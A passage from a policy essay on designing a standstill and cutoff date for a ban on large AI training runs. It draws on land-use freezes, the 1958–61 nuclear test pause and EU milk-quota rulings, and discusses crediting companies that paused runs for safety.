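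Negotiators could write a stricter standstill. From the day talks open, each government would forbid new runs above a stated size, forbid companies to enlarge current runs, and require them to declare both new and current runs. Each government would need to pass a short domestic law, ideally before the talks. American local governments often freeze building while they write new planning rules, because owners would otherwise hurry to build under the old ones. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

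Standstills are fragile when countries distrust each other. After the rush of tests in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests in the following weeks, which it must have prepared during the pause. The United States resumed two weeks later. Other countries could detect most of those explosions. A government that suspected secret AI training would have much less evidence, and might start its own run because it could not rule out that its rival had started one.

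A standstill can therefore do harm if only the more honest side observes it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by counting the chips at the largest known sites before the talks begin, even if they cannot yet tell how the chips are being used. Making the standstill short and renewable would also help, because a country that doubts its rival could let it lapse without breaking it. But companies will then prepare runs to start on each renewal date in case the standstill lapses.

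Leaks are a problem even among countries that trust each other. Governments need technical advice to choose thresholds, and many of the best advisers work for AI companies or used to. If officials discuss a ban for 180 days before announcing it, a company that learns of it on the first day could complete two runs the size of Run A on the smaller cluster. Such a leak would be dangerous, and unfair to companies that didn't hear about the ban.

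The best defence against racing is to announce the cutoff when talks open, before there is much to leak. Governments could publish a short statement that no run begun or enlarged after that day will qualify for protection, whatever the final terms. Like the Dutch press release, this would give companies legal warning before the law is finished. Companies cannot treat every such statement as binding forever, so it should lapse if legislators have not passed a ban within, say, a year. That deadline would also keep the ban's retroactive reach within Justice O'Connor's limit.

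This seems better than a date before any warning, which would stop slightly more runs but invite challenges from companies that had no chance to adjust. Legislators might still prefer the earlier date if there were strong evidence that insiders had started runs because of a leak. They could then apply it only to companies that knew of the plan, though this would be hard to prove.

### Companies that had already paused

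A past cutoff date can penalize a company for having been careful. Suppose a second run starts on the same day as Run A, on an identical cluster, but its developer pauses it for 39 days to fix a safety problem, about as long as OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in 2026. By the cutoff date, the second run has trained for 13 days instead of 52 and used 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it fails the 10²⁶ test that Run A passes. Even if the second run passed an easier test, a cap of twice the computation already done would limit it to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Run A could reach 3 × 10²⁶.

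The EU made a similar mistake with milk. In the late 1970s it paid farmers to stop selling milk for several years to reduce a surplus. In 1984 it introduced quotas based on each farmer's deliveries in a reference year. According to a judgment on the legal database BAILII, the Netherlands chose 1983, and farmers who had sold nothing that year because of the scheme received no quota. In *Mulder* and *Von Deetzen* (1988), the European Court of Justice ruled that excluding these farmers breached their legitimate expectations, because the EU had encouraged them to pause.

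The EU then gave these farmers a special quota, but limited it to 60% of their earlier production and used another cutoff date to exclude some of them. The European Court of Justice struck down both limits in *Karl Spagl v Hauptzollamt Rosenheim* (1990). The farmers had a stronger case than a laboratory that pauses on its own initiative, because the authorities had invited and paid them to stop. A laboratory that paused at a government's request would be in a similar position.

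Drafters could credit developers with the computation they would have done during a pause. The twin would receive 39 days' worth, or 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, toward both the test and the cap. It would then qualify on the same terms as Run A, but it would need 74 more days to finish instead of 35. This would treat the two developers equally but allow more frontier training after the cutoff. It would also encourage other companies to describe hardware failures and weak demand as safety pauses.

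Moving the cutoff 39 days later for that company would be worse. The company could use the extra time to start a run it had never planned, and every competitor would search its own records for a similar pause to justify an extension.

A safer credit would leave the training rules unchanged and extend the sunset on the company's existing models by the length of the pause. At $1 billion a quarter, 39 more days of service would be worth about $430 million, more than Run A's computing cost, and would add no new model. A company with no older model would not benefit, and would need cash or priority in applying for a licence instead. The credit should cover only pauses that the company announced or reported to a regulator before the cutoff was known, and chip records should confirm that training stopped. A cap of perhaps 90 days would limit the damage from false claims.

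Before any ban passes, governments could officially promise to credit documented pauses. Without that promise, a company that pauses in late 2026 risks having a later law count the lost time against it. At the 2% chance of a ban and the $8 billion value used earlier, this risk has an expected cost of up to $160 million. The promise would remove most of that cost and require no spending unless a ban passed. In the EU, *Mulder* would give companies some basis for enforcing it. In the United States, one Congress generally cannot bind the next, so companies would have to judge whether future legislators were likely to keep the promise.
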